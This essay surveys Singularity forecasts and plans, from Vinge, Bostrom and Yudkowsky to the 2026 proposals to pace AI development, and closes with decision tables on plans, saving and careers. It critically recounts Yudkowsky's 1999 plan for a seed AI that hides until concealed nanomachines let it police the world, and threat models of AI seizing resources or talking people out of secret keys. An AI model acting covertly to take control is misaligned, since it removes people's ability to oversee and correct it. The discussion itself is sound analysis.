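Nielsen also opposed what he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, which holds that future technology will do anything the laws of physics allow, so prediction is pointless. Even if technology reaches those limits, people don't yet know where they are, and they can learn more without building a superintelligence. Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity gave strong grounds for thinking that no signal can travel faster than light. In 1982 two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proofs used only facts known since the 1920s, so a limit can go unnoticed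 for decades after physicists know enough to find it.

Nielsen's example from computing is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a logic circuit so large that it is specified by a short description instead of drawn. A description a few hundred bits long can specify a circuit with more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case of this problem efficiently. Nielsen said the proof also covers quantum computers, but no one has proved this limit for them, although most experts would expect it to hold.

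Vinge once suggested that after a Singularity, any goal that people can state and objectively measure would be attainable, but he later accepted that Nielsen had found clear counterexamples. Such limits can help planners. For instance, if two people encrypt a message with a secret random key as long as the message and use the key only once, no amount of intelligence can break the code. But a superintelligence might persuade one of them to hand over the key. Nielsen recognised this weakness, and wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions.

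Bostrom thought economics might help with prediction if several independent agents compete, because some of their behaviour should follow from economic rationality. Suppose several AIs all need electricity. One that wastes it will have less left for growth than its rivals, so the more efficient AIs will eventually control most of the electricity. An observer could predict this without knowing the AIs' goals.

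Physical limits apply to any number of agents, but this prediction requires at least two, and Bostrom suspected that there might be only one. Such a singleton could waste electricity indefinitely. The prediction also requires the agents to stay separate, which the minds in Vinge's essay don't. Yudkowsky asked in his 1998 comment whether there would be "more than one abstractable agent" at all.

Bostrom's most ambitious idea, the track hypothesis, concerns the values of the first superintelligences. People will create or become these superintelligences, so they should be able to influence those values. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to keep its most fundamental values and to have the technology to make the world fit them. The future would then contain a fairly small number of "tracks", one for each value that many influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence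 appears. Once on a track, events would inevitably move towards a world with as much of that value as possible.

This wouldn't tell people everything. If the value were pleasure, they might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most of it, or imagine how that much pleasure would feel. Bostrom agreed that in this sense superhumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But people could still predict much of what superhumans would do.

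The hypothesis depends heavily on the creators getting the values right. Bostrom allowed for accidents but treated them as serious mistakes outside the main prediction. He said a superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, but that it was hard to see why anyone would build a superintelligence like that. Someone might do so by accident, though, and if such accidents are common, there are far too many possible tracks to list.

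In 1998 Yudkowsky disagreed with Bostrom about whether the creators' values would last. He thought that superintelligences would work out what was truly good, and that imposing goals on them was dangerous because the words in a goal could change meaning. An AI told to serve humans might come to take "serve" to mean "exterminate". If every superintelligence arrived at the same values, its creators' choices wouldn't affect them, so trying to steer it would again be pointless.

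The number of agents also affects planning. A singleton can pursue whatever its creators valued. If several AIs compete hard, those that spend resources on beauty or kindness may lose to those that spend everything on growth. An observer would then predict the outcome better from economics than from the creators' values.

### Planning for a world without a Singularity

In his 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge gave a reason to plan even if nobody can predict what follows a Singularity. He compared our chance of imagining it to a flatworm's chance of imagining opera, and accepted that this makes long-term thinking impractical if a Singularity comes. But it may not come, and then planning more than fifty years ahead could be very important.

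Suppose a city is considering a sea wall that would last two centuries. Without a Singularity, the wall's benefits after the first fifty years would be worth 100 units. If there is a Singularity within fifty years, nobody can say whether the wall will do any good after that, so that possibility counts neither for nor against building it. If the city puts the chance of such a Singularity at 60%, it should value the later benefits at 40 units. At 95%, they are worth 5. If the city is certain one will happen, they are worth nothing, and it will plan only for the next fifty years.

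So a group that adopts the Singularity as a premise may neglect plans that its members' actual beliefs would support. But Vinge's argument doesn't help people who want to influence the Singularity itself.

### Changing the odds without knowing the outcome

The futurist David Wood includes outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee" in his definition of the Singularity, but he thinks people urgently need to prepare for it. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he borrows the idea of "singular points" from an 1873 essay by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. At these points, an influence too small to measure can have enormous results. Maxwell's examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest and a spore that blights all the potatoes. At a point between two valleys, an imperceptible deviation determines which one we go down,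 so prediction becomes impossible. Wood concludes that people must act before the Singularity is beyond their control.

Maxwell's idea doesn't establish this by itself, because even if a tiny push could send the rock either way, people need to know which way to push. Suppose a village lies in the western valley, and the rock has a 50% chance of falling on it. The villagers hammer in a wedge that reduces the chance to 30%. They still can't say where the rock will land, and they may know nothing about the eastern valley. They only need to know that they don't want the rock to hit the village, and that a wedge on the western side makes that less likely.

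People can change the probability of an outcome they can't describe. Parents in 1900 couldn't have described their great-grandchildren's jobs, but they made having great-grandchildren more likely by getting their children vaccinated against smallpox.

Wood's example is a nuclear bomb that a terrorist has wired to the random decay of a radioactive atom. Nobody can predict when it will explode, only that the result will be devastating. This case is easier than the Singularity, because people know what nuclear bombs do and that disarming one makes everybody safer. With superintelligence, people might agree that human extinction should be avoided but disagree about whether a particular action, such as helping a careful project finish first, makes extinction more or less likely.

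## Proposals to hasten, steer or slow the Singularity

In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted people to build a superintelligence as soon as possible and thought it safest not to specify its goals. In 2025 he co-wrote a book arguing that nobody should build one. Others who shared the premise have proposed steering the Singularity, spreading its power among many agents, or slowing it down. Each plan depends on what its proponents believed about how fast the change would be or how many powers would emerge.

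### Why hurry

Yudkowsky's comment for Hanson's exchange contains an argument with roughly four steps:

1. Questions about right and wrong have true answers.
2. A more intelligent mind is better at finding those answers.
3. It is also more likely to act on them.
4. It has more power to put them into practice.

He couldn't work out the ultimate good himself, so he treated creating higher intelligence as the best substitute. He concluded that people shouldn't impose their own goals on an AI, and wanted its goals to rest entirely on reasoning. If that reasoning went wrong, he thought, the AI would lose its goals and become inert, whereas an AI with imposed goals would keep acting.

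He knew that the first step was an assumption. If morality depends on who is judging, he wrote, he could be "suicidally wrong".

The third step is at least as doubtful. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, David Wood gives four reasons why a superintelligence might not be "superethical". Clever people are often unethical. An AI's ethics might differ from ours and give people no more weight than builders give an ant colony. The AI might have defects. Its makers might have programmed it so that it couldn't refuse a harmful order. Yudkowsky had accepted something like the second possibility. He wrote that if superintelligences exterminated people, their reasons would be so good that a person who became superintelligent would agree.

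In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) also gave a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on the moral premise. He argued that somebody would eventually create either a superweapon, probably through nanotechnology, or a superintelligence. It would be better for the superintelligence to come first, because it could at least have a conscience. Delay would also mean more deaths, because 150,000 people were dying every day.

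Two of the principles dealt with rivals. Under "Globalism", a Singularitarian had to be willing to share the fate of most of humanity. This excluded anyone who hoped to become the first upload and leave everyone else behind. Someone who expected the first group to control the universe could still qualify, as long as she would let another Singularitarian get there first. That willingness matters most if one project will leave the others behind, since its rivals would otherwise have good reason to sabotage it.

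"Nonsuppression" meant not trying to stop other people's technologies. Yudkowsky applied it even to nanotechnology, which he expected to cause a short, planet-wide war. He thought that for every person who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably another who felt the opposite, and that if they fought, less far-sighted organisations would end up in charge. He also expected that a law against one technology would soon lead to laws against them all.

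### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, worked out how to do it. The goal was at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent a catastrophe. His target was 2010, or preferably 2005, because he thought that was probably the deadline for beating more destructive technologies. The main steps were:

1. Write a new programming language and an open-source AI toolkit that volunteers everywhere could improve.
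2. Persuade businesses to use the AI as a programming assistant that finds bugs and makes software cheaper, so that an industry grows up around it.
3. Let copies of the AI share their improvements, and develop it until it can understand and speed up its own code.
4. Use a non-profit Singularity Institute to fund a "seed AI", which starts out less intelligent than people and repeatedly redesigns itself.
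5. Quietly rent a supercomputer, if necessary, and run the seed AI on it.
6. Let the resulting superintelligence take charge and invent molecular nanotechnology, ideally in a laboratory in the institute's basement.

Yudkowsky guessed that inventing the nanotechnology would take between a couple of hours and a couple of weeks. Tiny machines would then spread unnoticed across the world until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. The superintelligence would not reveal itself until then.

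Yudkowsky's plan depended on a hard takeoff. He expected the AI to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it. If the AI got stuck at the human level, he wrote, the project would have to go public and hope for the best. A soft takeoff would give governments and companies years to copy the project, regulate it or seize it.

The plan also requires only one success, and it ends with one mind policing the planet, a strange outcome for a movement that Yudkowsky traced to the "explicit antiauthoritarianism" of the Extropians. He wrote in the Principles that the Singularity belongs to humanity, but ordinary people had almost no part in the plan, and it is hard to see how most of them would have had any say. He thought the safest path needed rich supporters in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians, and opponents of technology who were preoccupied with other issues,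 but he doubted that this was possible. If a government banned the research, the project might have to move to Australia or China, or go underground.

Some of Yudkowsky's expectations about the technology have held up. Programming became an early, profitable use of AI and a way for AI to help build AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in four years AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But engineers achieved this mainly by training models on huge amounts of data, whereas Yudkowsky had expected programmers to write a separate module for each subject.

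### From haste to Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. In notes he added to the plan, Yudkowsky dropped the open-source project and said the AI industry might be unnecessary, because a private team could perhaps build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought. At this stage he still wanted to hasten the Singularity.

Yudkowsky came to doubt his moral premise more gradually. In his April 2001 revision of the Principles, he recalled having once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human being. By then he was working on "Friendly AI", the problem of designing an AI that stays benevolent towards people while it improves itself. He wanted the AI to be at least as good as people at moral philosophy, not merely to follow a kind of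 altruism its programmers had picked. He still hoped it would find a better morality than theirs, but he now thought its makers had to give it the ability to look for one.

In a series of autobiographical blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky described how he gave up the rest of the premise. He had first treated Friendly AI as a fallback in case morality turned out not to be objective. As he worked on it, he came to see a superintelligence as a process that steers the world towards whatever its goals specify. Intelligence alone would not give an AI good goals, so an AI without them would not look for them. He concluded that his earlier approach could have destroyed the world if it had worked.

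This reversed his practical advice. He had favored haste because he expected any superintelligence to discover what is good and do it, so every month of delay was a loss and it hardly mattered who built it. Once he thought that only a carefully designed one would be benevolent, a hurried project looked dangerous, even if its members meant well. He had seen a hard takeoff as an advantage because nobody would have time to interfere, but now he saw that nobody would have time to correct a mistake either.

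Bostrom proposed a broader way to steer, which he called differential technological development. He argued that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He thought that as long as research continued, people would eventually develop nearly every important technology that is possible, but that they could influence which came first.

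Small changes in timing can be enough to make a safety method arrive before dangerous AI. Suppose that the AI is 20 years away and the safety method is 25 years away. If extra funding brings the method forward by three years and restrictions delay the AI by three, the method arrives in year 22 and the AI in year 23, though neither change would have been enough alone.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that superintelligence should ideally come before advanced nanotechnology, because it could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky had wanted the same order, but under his rule against suppression he could pursue it only by speeding up AI. Bostrom's approach also allows people to slow nanotechnology, but it requires them to know which research increases danger and which reduces it. This can be hard to separate.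 For example, a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so it may attract money that speeds up dangerous research.

Wood's "Singularity Principles" are a more recent Singularitarian programme for steering the Singularity. Wood calls himself a "singularitarian", by which he means someone who thinks that AGI is possible, could arrive within a few decades, would transform human life, would be hard to control, and could turn out either terribly or wonderfully. He doesn't use the word to mean someone who wants to hurry. His 21 principles include questioning whether a technology is desirable, making systems open to audit, keeping human oversight, and halting development when people don't uphold the principles.

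In Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, Wood argues for adopting rules for AGI at once. He thinks AGI by 2030 can't easily be ruled out, although a date some time before 2050 is more credible. Getting the world to agree may also take a long time, as it has with climate change. The same rules would help with biotechnology and nanotechnology, even if AGI came late.

Wood expects a "winner takes all" result, in which the first company or army with AGI could dominate the rest. If he is right, it isn't enough for most developers to follow the principles, because one that ignores them might win. His programme therefore depends heavily on enforcement.

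### Keeping power dispersed

In 1998, Chislenko instead wanted to avoid having a winner at all. Many Extropians already distrusted central control. Early versions of More's Extropian Principles included "spontaneous order", the idea that people who are free to trade and experiment produce a better order than a planner could design.

Chislenko applied this idea to minds. His ideal was a "free-market Society of Mind", which combines economics with Minsky's theory that a mind consists of many simple agents working together. Its members would have different goals and would coordinate them without coercion, with safeguards to keep the system in balance. He feared the alternative, a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", named after the hive mind in *Star Trek*.

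He reasoned that today's technologies will influence how people build the future, so people have a duty to create tools that suit the world they want. He proposed research on systems of many interacting agents, game theory and contracts, designs for minds, new forms of social organisation, and secure communication that conveys meaning precisely. He also wanted a theory of personhood for beings that don't keep a fixed identity. He suggested that people frightened by rapid change should think of themselves as processes instead of things.

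Chislenko's own contribution was a model called the Hypereconomy. In an ordinary market, a thing has a single price, although its value depends on the situation. An umbrella, for instance, is worth far more to someone caught in the rain. Chislenko wanted independent agents to exchange information about how value varies with the situation. Other agents would coordinate them and settle who owns which knowledge, again without coercion.

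This programme requires a gradual change that leaves many agents with comparable power. Chislenko expected such a change because he didn't believe in a single point at which everything speeds up. But if one project could outgrow all the others in a week, the winner could end the market at any time. His safeguards would have to prevent this, and he didn't explain how they would work.

### Stopping or pacing AI

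Yudkowsky set out his later view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). They argue that companies grow AI systems through training and can't choose exactly what those systems will want. If a superintelligence wanted almost anything other than what its makers intended, they say, it would use the world's resources for its own purposes and leave nothing for people. Nobody could learn from the mistake, because the first real test would come when the AI was already too powerful to stop.

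Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt, with strict monitoring of the chips that AI needs. They suggest that anyone who owns more than a set number of chips, perhaps as few as eight of the most advanced from 2024, should have to accept monitoring. Yudkowsky still thinks, as he did in 1999, that one successful project anywhere will decide everyone's fate, but he now expects it to kill everyone, so a halt in most countries would not be enough. The argument depends less on the speed of takeoff, because a slower one would give people longer to react but wouldn't give the AI better goals.

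The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) made a milder request. In it, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to buy time, rather than an immediate slowdown, in case automated research sped up progress until nobody could understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

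Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, and Gibson covered it in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). According to The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026), he argued that AI's capabilities are improving faster than people's ability to understand, align and control it. He wanted to slow progress enough for safety research and independent evaluation to catch up.

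On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that dozens of engineers had moved from expanding the models' abilities to areas such as safety and monitoring. Amodei said that voluntary measures weren't enough and proposed principles for a federal law, including risk assessments before each training run, mandatory testing, and independent evaluators inside the companies.

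In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez gives a good example of why a law might be necessary. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

### What a waiting period would do

Amodei also proposed a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models.

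A required wait after each new model would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. Suppose a company takes six months to build its first new model, three months to build the second, six weeks to build the third, and so on. Without a minimum, an unlimited number of generations could fit into a year. If the company must wait two months after finishing each model, it can finish only seven in two years.

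In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports estimates from forecasters at the AI Futures Project that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. If companies kept up a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

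By contrast, the six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. It happens once, and the company keeps improving its methods during it, whereas the waiting period applies to each new model. All these figures are medians and very uncertain. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, so a rule that covered only big advances would cause less delay.

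UA.News reports that a few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such a limit is harder to apply than a waiting period because there is no agreed measure of intelligence beyond the human level.

### The case against slowing down

Yudkowsky's old argument about deaths still applies to these proposals. At his figure of 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would mean about 55 million deaths if the Singularity would have prevented all of them. In a world of about eight billion people, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by about 0.7 of a percentage point. People who think the risk is tiny, or that delay won't reduce it, should therefore oppose the delay, while those who agree with Yudkowsky's later view should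 accept a very long one. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whose loss would make extinction much worse.

80,000 Hours points out, however, that people could keep benefiting from today's models while companies stopped building stronger ones. By August 2025, generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of total working hours, according to research cited by The National, so businesses could still do much more with the models they had. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) even defends pacing on accelerationist grounds: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." These are good answers to investors worried about productivity, but they offer less to patients whose diseases only a more capable AI could cure.

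The other main objection is that a country that slows down will hand the lead to its rivals. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that "when ultratechnology is outlawed, only outlaws will have ultratechnology." President Trump has refused to slow AI, and the Associated Press reported in September 2026 that he had vowed never to "stifle" it. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China called the American companies' proposals a "Cold War tactic". A trailing country has reason to be suspicious, because if everyone slows down together, the leader stays ahead.

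Amodei uses this objection against a complete halt. In a passage Lifland quotes, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei disagree partly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. If a few months are enough, the United States can slow down alone and probably stay ahead. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far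 longer than the American lead over China, so he sees no way to make the risk very small without an agreement.

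## Choosing plans when the number and speed are unknown

Each of these plans suits one kind of Singularity better than others, so people who don't know which kind to expect need a way to compare plans. Mitchell Porter suggested one in his comment for Hanson's 1998 exchange. He would collect every scenario, including those without a Singularity, and identify the assumptions on which they differ. The questions these assumptions answer would become the axes of a "scenario matrix". Each cell would be one possible set of answers, and an empty cell would be a kind of future that nobody has thought through.

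Such a matrix soon gets too big to use, since ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 cells. Vinge found the approach attractive, but noted that some scenario work is better done with three or four cases and a few wildcards. For him, the point of comparing scenarios was to find symptoms to watch for and the safest strategies.

### Five cases and three plans

A small matrix needs only three questions: whether a Singularity happens, whether it is gradual or sudden, and whether it produces one power or several. Two answers to each question give eight cases, but speed and number don't matter if no Singularity happens, so only five remain.

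Suppose a foundation can pay for one of three plans: work on the goals of the first superintelligent system, agreements among rival projects, or general resilience, such as backup power and stocks of food and medicine. All the numbers in this table are invented. The scores measure how much good each plan would do in each case.

| Case | Probability | First system's goals | Agreements among rivals | General resilience |
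|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Singularity | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradual, several | 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Gradual, one | 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Sudden, several | 0.2 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Sudden, one | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| **Expected value** | | **3.5** | **3.1** | **3.0** |

A plan's expected value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the probability of that case. Work on goals ranks first mainly because it scores 10 in the last case, where one system takes over before anyone can correct it. Agreements score 0 there because no rival is left to enforce them. Resilience does the most good if there is no Singularity, since ordinary wars and epidemics will still happen.

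Suppose the foundation moves 0.1 of probability from "sudden, one" to "sudden, several". Work on goals falls to 2.8, agreements rise to 3.8 and resilience stays at 3.0, so work on goals drops from first place to last and agreements become the best plan. The foundation has changed only its view of how many powers would emerge, not of whether a Singularity will happen or how fast it would be. A shift of 0.03 is enough to put agreements ahead.

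Speed can change the ranking too. If the foundation instead moves 0.1 of probability from "sudden, one" to "gradual, one", the expected values are 3.0 for goals, 3.3 for agreements and 3.2 for resilience. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within three percentage points. Christiano and Kokotajlo, who had each thought about the subject for years, were 40 points apart on the chance of a soft takeoff.

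Splitting the money makes the exact ranking less important. The first grants in a field usually do more good than later ones because they go to the best projects. If half the money does three-quarters of the good that all of it would do, dividing it equally between work on goals and work on agreements gives 0.75 × (3.5 + 3.1), or about 5, compared with 3.5 for spending it all on goals or 3.1 for spending it all on agreements.

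### What the table leaves out

The same mistake can distort both the probabilities and the scores. Someone who overestimates how quickly AI will improve itself will give "sudden, one" too high a probability, and will probably also exaggerate how much depends on the first system's goals. If the right numbers are 0.1 and 5 instead of 0.2 and 10, that cell adds 0.5 to the total instead of 2. Asking ten more people for estimates won't help much if they all learned about the subject from the same mailing list.

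The table also leaves out whether the foundation can change its plan later. If the foundation could find out which case was coming before it spent anything, it would pick the best plan for that case, and its expected value would be 6.6, nearly twice that of the best plan now. It can't learn that much, but it may learn something each year, so a plan it can drop may be better than a permanent one with a slightly higher score. For example, a company can keep a dangerous AI design secret and publish it later, but it can't undo publication.

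Some plans change the probabilities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, mentions the proposal to merge all work on AGI into one project. This might reduce the pressure to neglect safety, but it could also make it easier for a few people to seize power. In the table, the merger would move probability from "several" to "one". MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that faster progress in algorithms now might make a later explosion less abrupt, because fewer software improvements would be left for AI to make.

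The foundation can't use the scores to judge whether such a shift is good, because they measure how much a plan helps within a case, and a plan may help most in a terrible case. A fire engine does the most good in a town with many fires, but the town would be better off with fewer fires. To judge a plan that changes the odds, the foundation would have to score the whole outcome of each case.

Finally, a guaranteed score of 3 has the same expected value as a 30% chance of 10. A cautious foundation might still prefer resilience, although it came last in the first table, because it always does some good and the other two plans might do none. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighed faster economic growth from AI against existential risk, and its results were "extremely sensitive" to how risk-averse humanity is.

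### Robust and specialised preparations

A robust preparation helps in several of the five cases, while a specialised one helps in only one or two. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour measures that improve decisions in many areas and targeted measures that look good across many possible futures. The table shows how some of their suggestions apply to the five cases.

| Preparation | Where it helps | Main weakness |
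|---|---|---|
| Train civil servants to use the best AI models, and let them do so | All five cases | Officials may have no time to ask for advice in a very sudden change |
| Agree on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers | Mostly the gradual cases | A company might pass it before outsiders can measure it |
| Spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries | Mostly the cases with several powers | More governments would have to agree to any halt |
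| Get rivals to promise to share power, whoever wins | The cases with one power | The winner may break the promise |
| Require broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System | Only after extremely fast growth | It does nothing about earlier dangers |

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many preparations would have little downside if an intelligence explosion never came. One example is an if–then commitment, in which a company promises to add protections if tests show that its AI has a dangerous ability. Until then, the company pays only for testing and planning. This is a good argument for such commitments and for training officials, but a poor one for an international halt, which would be expensive even if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

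They also ask which problems people can leave for a superintelligent AI to solve. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, searching for drugs by hand today brings only a short-lived benefit. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology for later. But people can't leave a problem that arrives before the AI able to solve it. For instance, a politician might use an AI that is very good but not yet superintelligent to take over a country, and would then control the better AI that came afterwards. Other solutions, such as negotiating a treaty or replacing a bad leader, take years however capable AI becomes.

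Leaving a problem for superintelligence to solve is a specialised plan too, though, because it works only if superintelligence arrives soon and helps people. If there is no Singularity, a laboratory that stopped looking for drugs will have wasted decades.

Promises to share power must also be made early. Two countries that don't know which will win might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. If a country's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble only 0.2. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share, so the deal must be binding and made beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making it credible would be very hard, though AI might help.

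If such a promise could hold, agreements should score above 0 in "sudden, one". A score of 3 would raise their expected value from 3.1 to 3.7 and rank them first even with the original probabilities.

A preparation that helps in only one case can still be worthwhile if that case is bad enough. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones makes such an argument about spending to reduce the risk that AI kills people. He starts from the value people put on avoiding death, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Spread over twenty years, that value could justify spending 5% of GDP annually, depending on how well the spending reduces the risk. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of GDP annually is justified even if the welfare of future generations is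 given no value.

Yudkowsky's 1999 plan for a secret seed AI would work only if the change was sudden, one project won, and the winning AI was benevolent. Pursuing the plan also made that scenario more likely.

### Whether to save more or less

Individuals face the same uncertainty with less money. In 1998, More argued against a sudden Singularity, but said that in case he was wrong, he would tighten his seatbelt, keep taking the smart drugs and treat all computers with the greatest respect. These precautions required little sacrifice. Saving for retirement is harder because it means giving up a lot now for a world that may never exist.

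In January 2026 Elon Musk told people not to worry about saving for retirement. He thought AI and robots would make goods so plentiful within 10 to 20 years that "it won't matter". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) reports that he later repeated the claim on X. Several retirement experts disagreed. One wealth manager pointed out that earlier inventions had raised productivity without spreading the gains evenly.

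The Straits Times column *AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement* takes a simple version of Porter's approach by considering four futures. If AI resembles railways or electricity, markets will rise, but probably not enough to make up for too little saving. If it speeds up invention, people may live longer and need money for more years. If it disappoints, share prices may fall and stay low for years. Saving is unnecessary only if AI kills everyone. The column passes rather quickly over Musk's own scenario, in which even a very long retirement might cost almost nothing.

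On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made an argument that supports Musk's side. They argued that anyone who expects transformative AI soon has a reason to spend now. People who expect it to make them rich want to enjoy some of the money early, and people who expect it to kill them have no use for savings. If many people expected it, lenders would be scarce and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would have to rise. Since real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong.

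One forum reader answered the part about doom with an idea from card games. A player who is losing should assume that the remaining cards could still save the game, and play for that. Similarly, someone who borrows heavily because they expect the world to end will be in trouble if it doesn't.

The part about riches depends on how useful an extra dollar will be afterwards. In the discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one participant guessed it would be less useful because people would already have plenty. Another thought it might be more useful because people might live much longer.

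It also depends on who gets the riches. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled an economy in which AI takes over all human work on an unknown date and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% a year to 30%. Each household then gets some AI labour in place of its own. If everyone else has average wealth, a household with r times the average gets this multiple of the average amount of AI labour:

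r^λ

The number λ measures how strongly the amount a household gets depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount. If λ is 1, a household with twice the average wealth gets twice as much as one with average wealth, and if λ is 2, it gets four times as much.

Households in this model all have the same expectations about when AI will arrive, but λ changes how much they save. When λ is 0, they save less than usual, and for the first 5 to 12 years they spend down what they have, because they expect to be much richer later. When λ is 1, saving starts at about 80% of output, and interest rates on one-year loans start at 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% when λ is 0. So people couldn't tell from high interest rates alone whether households were saving too little or fighting over future wealth.

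Maresca calls the 80% figure extreme and expects real households to react less. All the households in the model start with equal wealth and save equally, so nobody gets ahead and giving up consumption gains them nothing. A commenter on *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* thought this conclusion could be misleading, because AI could add to the economy's supply of labour or capital. Savings that pay for more robots, for example, can make everyone richer as well as change who owns what.

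An invented example shows why even a confident optimist might save. A woman spends $40,000 a year, and each dollar she saves will be worth two when she retires. Assume that an extra dollar is half as useful to someone who spends twice as much. There are three possibilities:

- **Shared abundance:** she can spend $400,000 a year whatever she saves. A dollar saved is worth only a fifth as much to her as a dollar spent today.
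- **Lost wages:** AI takes her job, nobody compensates her, and she has $20,000 a year. A dollar saved is worth four times as much as one spent today.
- **Extinction:** a dollar saved is worth nothing.

If she gives these outcomes chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, a dollar saved is worth 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.28 times as much as a dollar spent today. She should save more, even though she thinks there is a 70% chance that her savings will be useless or nearly so. If she remains certain that everything will change but lowers the chance of lost wages to 10% and raises the chance of abundance to 60%, the figure falls to 0.52, and she should save less.

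She also has to decide what to buy. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a short model in which investors buy AI shares as insurance against a singularity that reduces what they can consume. According to its abstract, AI generated the paper. The idea makes sense for someone whose wages are at risk, if the companies she picks succeed and governments still respect her ownership of the shares.

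Real workers don't follow any of these models closely. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) reports that fear of losing a job to AI grew sharply among US workers between December 2024 and December 2025, and that more of them expected to save less. Economists usually expect worried workers to save more. Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) found in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* that trouble with the cost of living reinforced the effect of AI worries. Perhaps some people who would like to save more can't. The survey measured what people expected to do, which may differ from what they did.

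### Education and career

"Soon" is just as ambiguous for a student. Suppose she wants to influence how companies build AI and is considering a five-year doctorate. If AI takes over AI research in three years, she will graduate too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that machine-learning researchers have power now because companies need them, and could use it by collectively refusing to work for any company that crosses certain lines. They will lose most of that power once AI can do their jobs.

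That is a reason to leave university and start work, but the same paper gives a reason to study. If humans are still in charge during an intelligence explosion, they will have to make huge decisions quickly and may have no time to learn the background. A person who has spent years on international law or biology could be more useful than one who left early to join a company. She will probably be glad of the degree even if there is no Singularity.

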